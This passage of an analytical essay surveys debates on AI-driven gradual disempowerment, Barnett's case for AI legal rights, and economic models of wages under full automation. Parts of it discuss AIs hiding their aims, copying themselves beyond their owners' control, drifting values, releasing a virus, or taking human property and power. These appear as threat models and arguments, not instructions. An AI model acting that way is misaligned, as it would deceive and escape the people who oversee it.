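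Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it may not change the outcome. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the English revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters' strike worked because studios needed writers. A movement that waited until companies no longer needed workers, and governments no longer needed soldiers, would have far less bargaining power. The objection is strongest if people resist early, while their work is still valuable, and early job losses might give them a reason to.

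### What the authors would do

Drago and Laine want people to remain useful to powerful institutions for as long as possible, so that selfish officials and employers still have reasons to invest in them. Their programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise.

To avert catastrophes, Drago and Laine ask governments to fund better defences against pandemics, hacking and AI systems that escape control. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. These defences would be worth having anyway, but Drago and Laine also fear that after a disaster governments would put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then have little need for anyone else.

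Diffusing AI means giving ordinary people tools that make their own work more valuable. Later, when human work is worth less, each person would have AI systems that serve their interests and a share in owning and controlling the AI economy. Drago has since co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and discusses its privacy-preserving approach in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Finally, democratising institutions means tying them more closely to the public before their incentives change.

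Drago and Laine describe a problem with their own plan to keep people useful. In their imaginary office of 2030, keeping humans involved slows the AI system down and makes its results worse. Tools that help workers could delay this, but once it happened, firms would have the same reason to drop the workers. Drago and Laine accept that human work will eventually lose most of its value, so in the long run their plan relies on widely shared ownership and on institutions that remain loyal to people.

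Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking what share of economic output AI produces and what share of major corporate decisions it makes. They also want limits on AI influence and stronger human control over institutions, but they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

*Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. The tax would replace some of the revenue now raised from wages, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI companies for income, a situation *Position* itself compares to a rentier state. A government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and cut their benefits, unless voters or courts could still prevent it.

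## Matthew Barnett's case for a peaceful and prosperous obsolescence

Barnett expects much of what Drago, Laine and Kulveit fear. He thinks people will lose their jobs to machines, and later most of their power. Unlike the other three, he expects most people to be safe, rich and retired afterwards.

Readers often miss that Barnett thinks biological humans are very unlikely to remain dominant by almost any measure. He said this in reply to a critic who had grouped him with economists who think AI will matter a great deal to the economy while humans stay on top. He expects artificial minds, and people who have upgraded their own, to hold most of the wealth, political influence and social power. He also expects fundamental legal reforms to make room for non-human minds. But he thinks all this will happen without a massacre. People would have time to prepare, and would then retire comfortably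 or join the AIs by uploading their minds to run as software on a computer.

The critic wondered how people with no work to sell could trade. Barnett answered that they can trade whatever they own, including property and the benefits a government pays them. A retired couple who sell shares to pay for a cruise are trading, though neither has worked for years.

Barnett puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at about 1%, but he counts AIs as intelligent life. The figure therefore excludes a future in which AIs kill every human and survive. He does think a violent takeover is unlikely, but the 1% isn't his estimate of it.

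### Low wages and high living standards

Barnett's forecasts about wages and welfare could each be right without the other. Wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to live, as Barnett thinks they might, while income from other sources makes most people much better off.

When a reader asked how people would support themselves, Barnett listed interest, dividends, the sale of assets, government welfare, charitable donations and help from relatives. He added some jobs in which customers prefer a human, perhaps including childcare. Many pensioners already live on a mixture of these, and Barnett claims that a vastly richer economy could make such a mixture enough for most people.

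In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens live very well from their work. Citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, robots and software would do the migrants' jobs, and all of humanity would be in the citizens' position. The comparison shows that a small group can live well from work that others do, but Qataris also control the police and can deport migrants. Barnett expects AIs to hold most of the political power, so retired humans would be much less secure than Qataris are.

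Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, that would cost some $40 trillion, which is about one and a half times all American personal income in December 2025 but only about an eighth of what the larger economy would produce. The calculation assumes that governments would find something to tax as heavily as they now tax wages.

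Barnett and colleagues also compare adult work to child labour. Farm children used to start helping at about five, because families were too poor to let them play all day. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments outlawed most child labour. They suggest that the law may one day treat adult work as unnecessary or even inhumane. Children did benefit from losing their economic role, but they had parents who wanted to spend the new wealth on them, and it is less obvious who would do the same for adults.

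Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might live dreary lives or even starve, though they describe this risk as quite small for citizens of rich democracies. Most people live outside those countries. A farm labourer in Malawi has no shares, and his government doesn't have trillions to hand out, so he would depend on foreign generosity or on AI making food and medicine extremely cheap.

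A reader raised Kulveit and colleagues' concern that AIs could lawfully buy up the land people need for food. Barnett replied that mass destitution would be bad whether humans or AIs caused it, but that automation would create enough wealth to make providing for everyone very easy. This is a good reason to think the world could afford to feed people, but it leaves open who would pay.

### The selfish man who keeps the law

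Even the richest retirement depends on people keeping their property and pensions. Barnett doesn't think AIs have to care about people for that to happen. A reader told him that building an AI that followed the law, including its spirit, would amount to solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. Barnett disagreed, and described a man who cared only about himself.

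This man would sacrifice a stranger's life for a dollar if he faced no consequences. But he works out that if he cheats, even by exploiting loopholes, people will trust him less. Fewer of them will trade with him or sign long contracts, allies will be harder to find, and a hostile prosecutor and an unsympathetic jury might send him to prison. So he keeps the law, and generally its spirit too. His behaviour is hard to tell from anyone else's, except that he never gives to charity anonymously. People have laws because they don't all want the same things, and Barnett recalls James Madison's remark that angels would need no government.

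Barnett makes the same point with an AI that wants only paperclips. If its abilities were roughly human, it would do badly by stealing them, because people could catch it and switch it off, and then it would get no more paperclips. If the law let it earn and spend money, it could get a job and buy paperclips instead.

An AI might do what a person wants because it shares that person's values, or because the person pays it. Barnett thinks payment is far easier to arrange than shared values. He suspects that much of the disagreement about how hard alignment will be comes from differing views on whether payment could be enough.

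Barnett's example of the selfish man refutes the claim that a misaligned AI must break the law. One believable counterexample is enough, and most people have met somebody a little like him.

### What keeps the selfish man honest

The man obeys because of what other people would do to him if he didn't. Suppose he could embezzle $100,000, and getting caught would cost him the equivalent of $1 million in lost earnings and liberty. If he has a 40% chance of getting caught, his expected loss is $400,000, so he leaves the money alone. If he finds a method with only a 5% chance, his expected loss falls to $50,000, and he takes the money, even though his character hasn't changed.

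A more capable agent may be better at hiding what it does, which lowers the chance of punishment. An agent that needs no human customers or colleagues also loses less when people shun it. Barnett says his conclusion probably holds at least for AIs of about human ability, but he grants that AIs far more powerful than humanity might have strong reasons to break the law.

In a long exchange with Barnett, one critic argued that the selfish man also benefits from living among people unlike him. Most people never consider whether they could get away with murder, because they care deeply about behaving in ways that people they respect would approve of. Perhaps one person in a hundred lacks this feeling, and the other 99 include nearly all the police officers, judges and tax inspectors. If everybody were like the selfish man, somebody would have to work out what would stop each officer from taking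 bribes and who would watch the people with the weapons.

Barnett replied that the main reason people rarely cheat is that cheating usually fails. Societies arrived at property, contracts and other institutions by trial and error, and people came to feel strongly about the rules only after they had proved useful. When some form of cheating does work, it spreads, as it did when students found that ChatGPT could do their schoolwork. Institutions then have to change until honesty is the better strategy again. He expects rational AIs to adopt similar norms when they face similar problems.

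The schoolwork example supports the critic's case at least as much as Barnett's. If many students cheat once cheating is easy, they were honest before partly because cheating was hard. Schools can respond with supervised exams because teachers still control the classroom. Humans could not respond this way to AIs they were no longer able to supervise, and would need other AIs to supervise them.

The critic also described an AI that expected to double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40% chance of getting caught. AIs don't get sick, so a pandemic might suit some of them. Barnett thought this would be a bad bet in the near future, when it would damage the economy and the survivors could retaliate. Later, he argued, people would have so little influence that AIs would seldom need to remove them, just as hunter-gatherers seldom obstruct anyone's plans today. That may well remove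 one motive for violence, but farmers who had little to fear from hunter-gatherers still took most of their land because they wanted it. Barnett's best answer is that humans, unlike most victims of conquest, would already belong to the same legal system as the AIs.

### A legal system that AIs enforce

Barnett predicts that AIs, not human police officers, will enforce the law against superintelligent machines, and that their law will descend from today's and keep many of its features. Since humans keep one another in check, he sees no reason why powerful AIs couldn't do so too. He complains that critics write about superintelligences as if they were gods, when any AI will be physical and limited. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise.

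He also expects AIs to inherit human customs. Robbing retired humans could be as unpopular among AIs as robbing the elderly is among people now, and many AIs would fear the precedent.

Suppose a widow owns a flat and draws a state pension in a city where AI judges decide every case. If a company's AI seized her flat, a court might well return it, because other owners would want to know that their own property was safe. Her pension is less secure, since a legislature can cut it without breaking any rule. Barnett himself expects fundamental reforms, and a legal system descended from today's can still lose the parts that protect her. English law descends from courts that once upheld serfdom, and England no longer has serfs. That change was good, but it shows that legal continuity doesn't determine which rights survive.

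Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, offers a reason for restraint that doesn't require AI police. In his simple model, a greedy, misaligned superintelligence stops short of taking everything, under conditions he considers surprisingly weak. He draws partly on the idea of an all-encompassing interest, in which a ruler who takes a cut of everything his subjects produce makes himself poorer if he ruins them. This incentive protects productive subjects best, and people who produced nothing would need to be valuable to the ruler in some other way. Even a ruler who stopped short of taking everything could leave them far poorer than Barnett's pensioners.

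### Why he would give AIs legal freedoms

Barnett's main policy proposal follows from the paperclip example. He thinks AIs that can make long-term plans and act independently will probably appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world, and that some of them will want things people don't. Their owners will be able to modify or delete them. An AI in that position has good reason to hide its aims, copy itself to a computer its owner doesn't control, or campaign for its freedom. If people respond only with tighter controls, Barnett expects mistrust to escalate on both sides.

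Barnett would let sufficiently capable AIs own themselves, hold property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. They would have no right to steal or kill, and people would extend the freedoms cautiously and keep some technical controls. An AI that wanted paperclips could then admit it and earn the money to buy them. Barnett thinks people would lose little from the policy if alignment turned out to be easy, because AIs that wanted to help people could give their earnings away.

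Barnett draws here on Salib and Goldstein's (2026) work on AI rights, which uses game theory to argue that current law will probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disempowering the other, whatever the other does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). If legal rights allow enough trade to make peace worth 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, though each would still attack if it expected the other to.

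But once robots could do the work that AIs had been hiring people for, the value of peace to the AIs might fall back towards 3.

Cheap copying could also weaken AIs' reasons to keep the bargain. A reader told Barnett that AIs were unlikely to earn more than the cost of running them. Barnett saw nothing inherently wrong with that, and thought early AIs might earn more while they were still scarce. He suggested that if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could sell its own labour, it might charge $20 a month and earn more than its hosting cost. But once AI wages had fallen to running costs, an AI that lived on its wages would have nothing left to spend on its own goals, such as making paperclips, and the right to sell its labour would give it little reason to obey the law. AIs that had saved early, or that owned land or chips, would have more to lose by breaking it.

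Barnett's critic also doubted that rights would end deception. Owning property can help an AI get more paperclips, but owning property and secretly breaking safety laws might get it even more. Whatever limits people set, some AIs will look for ways to break them. Barnett agrees that his proposal wouldn't restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake. He thinks such AIs would be unusual, and that under good laws the vast majority could gain more by complying than by breaking the rules.

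### Upgraded people

Barnett expects some people to enhance themselves rather than remain ordinary human pensioners. He listed reasons why people could probably keep much of their property, and wrote that the most important might be their eventual ability to upgrade their own intelligence. He and his colleagues think people alive today may see brain augmentation and mind uploading.

Someone who could think as well as an AI would be much harder to cheat. Upgrading would also blur the boundary between humans and machines, so it would be harder for AIs to agree to rob humans in particular. And upgraded people would presumably want to protect their unmodified parents and friends.

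One reader agreed that upgrades would come but expected them to take a long time, because people would first have to learn how to alter their minds without losing their values. AIs and the more reckless humans wouldn't wait. Upgrading also might not restore wages. An uploaded accountant is a program, so if even one good accountant is willing to make unlimited copies of herself, the copies will compete with every other accountant. Barnett's forecast could still be right, since he expects people to live mainly on property and transfers, but people who couldn't afford an upgrade or didn't want one would still need somebody to protect them.

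### From a tale of doom to Mechanize

In 2023 Barnett posted an outline of the AI doom scenario he thought most likely. In this scenario, AI and robots go from producing about 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire, keeping their official titles but handing over the real power. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for humans, although their values differ slightly from human ones. Then those values drift, the AIs decide to follow different rules, and humans end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely and very bad. He put its probability below 50%, mainly because people could ask honest AIs to predict the danger and help them avoid it.

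Later he separated violent disempowerment, in which AIs seize power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people lose most of their relative wealth and influence through lawful change and voluntary trade. He considers the use of force wrong, but thinks a peaceful transfer of power could be morally good, or at least neutral, because he believes a sophisticated mind's preferences matter whether it runs on neurons or chips. He wouldn't count it as peaceful if AIs stole all of humanity's wealth or heated the atmosphere until people died, even without a war. He also draws a more hopeful conclusion from Millidge's comparison with the landed aristocracy, pointing out that many aristocrats invested in industry and prospered while their class declined.

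Barnett then co-founded Mechanize, which works on automating labour with the stated goal of reaching a fully automated future as soon as possible. He says a prominent member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do good, publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting an AI company.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accused Barnett and his co-founders of rationalisation, of being clever people who do harm and find clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. Another participant objected that they had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit pointed to the 2023 comment in reply. He said Barnett's prediction had hardly changed, but Barnett had gone from calling the outcome very bad to calling it inevitable and good, and trying to bring it about faster. Kulveit added that Barnett had apparently forgotten his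 own ideas for avoiding it.

Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He said the 2023 story was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, and that his mistake had been to write "disempowerment" without saying which kind he meant. He wants faster progress because he thinks AI-assisted medicine could save billions of lives, and he doubts that a pause would do much to prevent a violent takeover. He supports acceleration only if developers take adequate safety measures, and he makes no strong judgment about whether it is better for the very long run.

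His distinction explains part of the change, since a person can dread a coup and welcome a lawful transfer of power. But the 2023 story is peaceful almost to the end. People retire willingly, and the trouble starts when the AIs' values have drifted and the AIs stop listening to them. Barnett's later definition of peaceful disempowerment excludes that ending, but he needs his argument about incentives to explain what would prevent it. That argument is weakest once people have retired and can no longer punish anyone. Kulveit's accusation matters less, because a stake in automation is a reason to check Barnett's arguments closely but can't show that they are wrong.

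In late 2025 Barnett put more weight on what AIs would be like and less on what they would gain by obeying the rules. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers largely get the behaviour they train for. They reason that evolution could influence human motives only through genes, whereas training adjusts an AI's whole neural network directly. They see even the misconduct of existing chatbots, such as antisemitic outbursts, as human rather than alien. But AIs with human-like motives might still take people's property, since humans have robbed one another throughout history.

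Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that developers will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off like a tool but which couldn't easily conquer the world either. While AIs were in this middle range, developers could watch for problems and correct them. Microsoft is a good model of Barnett's selfish man, because it has customers to keep and governments can fine it. Developers could use this period to test whether AIs respected people's property, but they couldn't fully test what AIs would do once the AIs no longer needed human customers and no government could make them pay a fine.

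## Whether cheap AI labour pushes human wages below the cost of living

Machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800, yet economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok puts the labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, at 50–60% for at least 200 years. He takes this as evidence that human labour will keep its value even if AI learns to do every job. He attributes the share's apparent fall since the 1990s to poor measurement, because employers now pay more of a worker's income as health insurance and pensions.

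Tabarrok thinks several forces offset the jobs lost to machines. When farm machinery made food cheaper, families spent the savings on clothes and cars, and the firms that made them hired more people. Computers replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, but they also made secretaries, engineers and stock traders more productive, and employers paid more to hire these workers. People also have to build, run and repair the new machines.

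AGI could do those new jobs too. Tabarrok replies that ordinary workers have already faced this kind of competition. Over three centuries, population growth, better transport and telephones brought tens or hundreds of millions of rivals into the average worker's labour market, many of them better than him at everything, and his pay still rose. A brilliant engineer can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so she teaches and leaves the assembly line to somebody else. While computing power is scarce, the owner of an AI system also has to choose which tasks to use it for. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, uses similar reasoning to conclude that machines able to do every task better than people would not necessarily do every task.

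The record may be less steady than Tabarrok believes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, reports that the American labour share fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. It also cites an estimate that new tasks for workers appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only half as fast over the next thirty years. More importantly, the comparison with human rivals overlooks that a brilliant rival has to eat, so she won't work for less than a living, and that her employer can't make a second copy of her.

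A falling labour share need not mean falling pay, though. If workers' share dropped from 60% to 30% while the economy grew fivefold, their total income would still be two and a half times what it was. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that growth matters as much as the labour share. Compensating for large job losses would be very hard at ordinary growth rates, but surprisingly easy if AI brought growth of 5, 10 or 15% a year.

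### When customers want a person

Some work would remain if customers wanted a human to do it, as in Barnett's example of Amish novelties. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of their income on human-made goods, workers' total earnings would be about 1.7 times what they are now.

In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows how even a mild liking for human work could have a large effect. He imagines people whose satisfaction is

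u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can bring up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But people are limited in number, so L stays put while K grows. In a market, the price of each good follows what one more unit of it is worth to buyers. With one unit of each, human-made goods take 9% of spending. With five units of machine-made goods they take 52%, and with ten units 99%. Nobody has come to like concerts any better. People simply have so much of everything else that a little more is worth almost nothing to them.

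Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because other things will stay scarce too. Nobody can make more natural beaches or historical artefacts. Companies suing each other each want better lawyers than the other side has, however good lawyers become, and armies compete in the same way, so spending on AI lawyers and weapons might never end. Human-made pleasures are also a small part of the economy now. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, less than mining, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

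Time is another obstacle, because people who go to a play give up an evening they could spend on something else. If machines make the alternatives wonderful, people may skip the play even when it's free. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver, however low the fare.

His best argument is that inventors keep giving people new things to buy. Songs take almost none of people's income today, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on songs. Coca-Cola could limit the supply of its original drink as it pleased, but rivals invented other drinks, and its share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. AI inventors would presumably develop new products faster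 than human inventors have.

Trammell admits that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and he can't rule out that such tastes will last. He expects them to slow the fall in labour's share of income without stopping it, but he takes no position on whether wages rise. Even a high labour share wouldn't guarantee that most people earn enough to live on, since a few famous performers could collect nearly all of it.

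### Barnett's formula

Barnett starts from the case where AI can replace a worker in every task. He uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how much an economy makes:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital. L counts human and AI workers together, because an employer can use either. The exponents say how strongly output responds. If a is 0.6, then 1% more workers produce about 0.6% more output. The wage is what one more worker adds:

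w = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so extra workers lower the wage, as they did in the bakery.

In an invented case, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and AI multiplies the number of workers by ten while the stock of factories, roads and machines only doubles. The wage falls to 10^(−0.4) × 2^0.4, or about 0.53, of its earlier level, so a person who earned $200 a day now earns about $105. Technology would have to become 1.9 times as productive to bring her wage back to $200. At 1% growth a year, the rate Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States without AI, that would take 65 years.

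The result depends on whether capital or labour grows faster. If capital also rose tenfold, her wage would return to $200 even without better technology. In 2024 Barnett claimed that wages would stay high if capital proved easier to scale than labour, and the formula supports this. If capital rose tenfold and labour only doubled, she would earn about $380. But if companies can copy approved AIs freely, as his critic expected, the number of workers will grow as fast as companies can install chips. This objection is strong for office work but weaker for baking and building, because robots are machines that have to be built too, and a country that can build robots quickly can probably build ovens quickly as well.

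Another critic asked why Barnett counts AI as labour at all. Power looms and freight trains also did people's work, but economists count them as capital, and more capital raises wages in the same formula. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find that automation that lowers the labour share is more likely to raise wages than to cut them. They prove that wages peak at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

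For example, suppose that in Barnett's formula A is 1, b is 1 − a, and each worker has ten units of capital. The wage is then 1.51 when a is 0.6, rises to 1.60 when a is 0.43, and falls to 1.26 when a is 0.2. Giving machines a bigger part in production helps workers at first, because machines are plentiful, but past a certain point workers contribute too little to gain from it.

This is reassuring about machines that still leave work for people. Power looms needed operators, so more looms made operators more valuable, whereas automatic telephone exchanges eliminated telephone operators' jobs. AGI in Barnett's sense would eliminate the need for human workers in every job, including jobs not yet invented. If AI falls short of that, it is more natural to count it as capital, and his pessimism about wages is much less justified.

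### What happens when land runs short

To allow for the scarcity of land, Barnett adds it to the formula as W:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

The three exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output. Because land is fixed, doubling only labour and capital gives less than twice the output, and each worker produces less.

In another invented case, suppose a is 0.55, b is 0.35 and c is 0.10. Labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, so capital keeps up with labour and the problem in the first example doesn't arise. Output grows about 500-fold. The wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), so it falls by almost exactly half. Technology would have to double to offset this fall.

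Half of today's pay would still feed most people in rich countries. Suppose a worker earns $150 a day and needs $50 to live on. With these exponents and no better technology, labour and capital would have to grow about 59,000-fold before her pay fell to $50. But her living costs would rise too, because food and housing take up a lot of land and land rents rise along with output. In the thousandfold case, an acre costs 500 times as much to rent, and her day's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. She could go hungry while her pay still bought plenty of clothes and furniture. Barnett imagines a similar case, in which so many AIs run on land across the solar system that people can no longer afford to grow food on it.

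Whether wages fall also depends on how fast labour and capital grow. If they grow by 3% a year, they take about 234 years to grow a thousandfold, and wages stay level if technology improves by 0.3% a year. If they double every year, they grow a thousandfold in ten years, and keeping wages level requires technology to improve by about 7% a year, which AI researchers might achieve.

Barnett expects better technology to keep wages up for many years, but not for ever, because physics limits productivity. At just 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the economy would behave as farming societies did before the Industrial Revolution, when each rise in population left less land per worker and pushed pay back towards subsistence.

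He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. He expects new technology to make human work more productive for some time, which lowers his estimate for 2045. He also allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to let AI govern or manage until it has proved reliable.

These odds are Barnett's judgement, and different numbers in the formula could produce almost any answer. The argument from physics does little to support the odds, since a limit that might be thousands of years away can't make a crash likely by 2125. Odds as high as 2 in 3 depend on AI filling the available land and using up the available energy within a century, or on capital lagging far behind the number of AI workers.

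### Why comparative advantage sets no floor

Suppose a robot costs $24 a day to run and can make either 240 loaves or 24 chairs in that time. Ignoring materials, a loaf costs 10 cents and a chair costs $1. Omar can make 20 loaves or 12 chairs in a day. The robot is faster at both, but Omar is half as fast as the robot at chairs and only a twelfth as fast at bread, so his comparative advantage is in chairs. Making them earns him $12 a day instead of the $2 he would earn from bread, but he needs $50 a day to live.

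Like the bakers competing with the $30 robot, Omar can't charge more than the $12 a robot would cost for the same work. If the robot's cost drops to $2.40 a day, Omar's pay drops to $1.20, and nothing in the principle stops it from falling further.

But bread has also become ten times cheaper, so Omar's chairs still buy 120 loaves. Cheaper robots would leave him no poorer if they made everything he needed and the materials became cheaper at the same rate. But his bread and his room both require land, which doesn't get cheaper, and he may be bidding for it against a company that wants to build a data centre. Cheap AI labour can push his pay below the cost of living only if something he needs is scarce, which could be land or energy in the long run, or factories for the first few years.

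AI may easily outbid Omar for those things. Barnett points out that people get tired, lose concentration and forget, so an AI without these weaknesses would get more work out of each unit of energy, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain. An owner of energy would then earn more by using it to run another AI than by using it to feed him.

### Byrnes's trilemma

Economists have equally good historical reasons to expect AI labour to be expensive and to expect it to be cheap. When a population grows, people find new and useful things to do, so the price of labour holds up. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and get better at making it, so its price falls. Either rule could apply to AGI, which is both a worker and a manufactured product. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, complains that each side of the debate relies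 on one of these rules and ignores the other.

Byrnes thinks anyone who believes both that labour always finds valuable work and that factories always bring prices down must expect the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year. If AI labour is expensive, companies can make enormous profits by building more chips and robots. If it is cheap, entrepreneurs, who could themselves be AI systems, can make enormous profits by finding new uses for it. Supply and demand therefore keep increasing each other. Most economists consider such growth absurd, because long experience also suggests that economies never grow that fast. They therefore face a trilemma, in which they have to give up this belief or one of the other two.

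Byrnes guesses, based on how much calculation a human brain does, that an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour at today's prices. A person who worked ten hours at 10 cents an hour would earn a dollar. To earn $50 in that time, she would have to get fifty times as much done per hour as the AI.

One reader objected that a price is high or low only relative to other prices, so a chip could be expensive compared with a toy and cheap compared with a house. A day's work could then buy more sushi than it does now but much less land, as in Omar's case. The trilemma also leaves out the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations, however much money is available, so AI labour might stay expensive for some years while growth was fast but not explosive. If Byrnes is right about explosive growth, though, the problem of land becomes more urgent, because an economy that doubled every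 year would soon run into the limits of the land available.

### What it costs to replace a person

The most optimistic formal result comes from *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. He distinguishes essential work, which must expand for the economy to grow, such as producing energy, from work the economy could grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of essential work, sometimes alongside people, and people alone may still do some of the rest.

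A person's pay then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace her. Suppose an AI needs four units of computing power to do a nurse's job for a day, and each unit could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods. Replacing her for a day would mean giving up $200 worth of goods, so she can earn up to $200. Adding more computers doesn't lower this limit in Restrepo's model, because each new unit still produces $50 worth of goods. People whose work nobody automates earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

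The labour share still falls to almost nothing, because the number of computers keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day do 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would together do fewer than 10²⁸.

Yet he proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a town without AI and worked as people do now, they would produce as much per head as they do today. If that were more than they could earn outside, moving people to such towns would raise the economy's output, and in a competitive market this would already have happened. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as today's. This holds for workers as a group, but some occupations could still lose.

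But the town needs fields and electricity, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land or energy is scarce, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of both. He adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but her neighbour who rents could go broke. Restrepo's proof and Barnett's forecast are therefore compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about land.

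Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given. Byrnes would question whether that growth would stay moderate if every new computer is so profitable. The faster companies build computers, the sooner they need the town's land and electricity.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If AI becomes able to do every task, wages collapse, and they may fall earlier if automation far outpaces capital accumulation. Scarce resources that nobody can produce could make the fall worse.

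Wages can collapse and still end up higher than they were before AI. While AI can't yet do the last part of a nurse's job, hospitals may pay her a great deal because nobody else can do it. In Restrepo's model, that premium disappears once AI can do that part too. Her pay might rise from $150 before AI to $400 at the peak, then fall to $200. The drop is sudden if better software causes it, and gradual if companies first have to build enough computers.

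Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that less skilled people become redundant only if AI can work without a human, there is more computing power than useful tasks to give it, and new tasks are too expensive to create. Creating a task means specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and deciding who is liable for mistakes. Suppose an AI's work on a task is worth 80 cents. If setting up the task costs 50 cents, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until computers are scarce, and the use of a computer earns the remaining 30 cents. If setting it up costs 90 cents, they stop creating tasks, computers stand idle and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

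Garicano's example of AI that still needs people is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 software was beating radiologists on some tests. Garicano reports that demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record highs, because scans vary in practice and somebody has to take responsibility. His model gives good reasons to expect that people will keep earning something, but it doesn't show that they will earn enough to live on. If people are paid for the computer time they save, and that time costs 30 cents, their wages can be positive but still very small.

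### What has happened so far

Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI had had relatively muted effects on the labour market as a whole, even though its use had grown rapidly. According to the US Census Bureau, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. Most of these firms used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that current AI affects about 14% of the tasks people do, and that people use it for about a tenth of the work within those tasks, or little more than 1% of all work.

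They put the gain on each such task at 35–57%, based on field trials and on firms that adopted AI early. An estimate drawn from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was nearly fivefold. Even the higher figure is for help with particular tasks, which is far short of doing somebody's whole job. Byrnes's price of 10 cents an hour is a guess about an AI that could do a whole job, and nobody has built one.

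Hardware may also limit how many such machines could work at once. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could do about 10²¹ operations a second, which by his figures for the brain matches the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 people. If each AI worker needed as much computing power as a brain, there would have been far too few of them in 2023 to compete with billions of human workers. The true number of possible AI workers could be much higher, because companies have installed many more chips since then and an AI may need far less calculation than a brain to do the same job.

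Averages can hide trouble in particular groups. Garicano cites payroll data in which employment of early-career workers fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. He also cites a study of customer support in which AI helped the least experienced staff most. Both can be true, because a tool that makes new employees better at their work may also let their employer hire fewer of them.

Korinek and colleagues work out what three scenarios, each with a different rate of AI progress, would mean for the United States by 2030. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. "Cognitive" jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices.

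| United States in 2030 | Without AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
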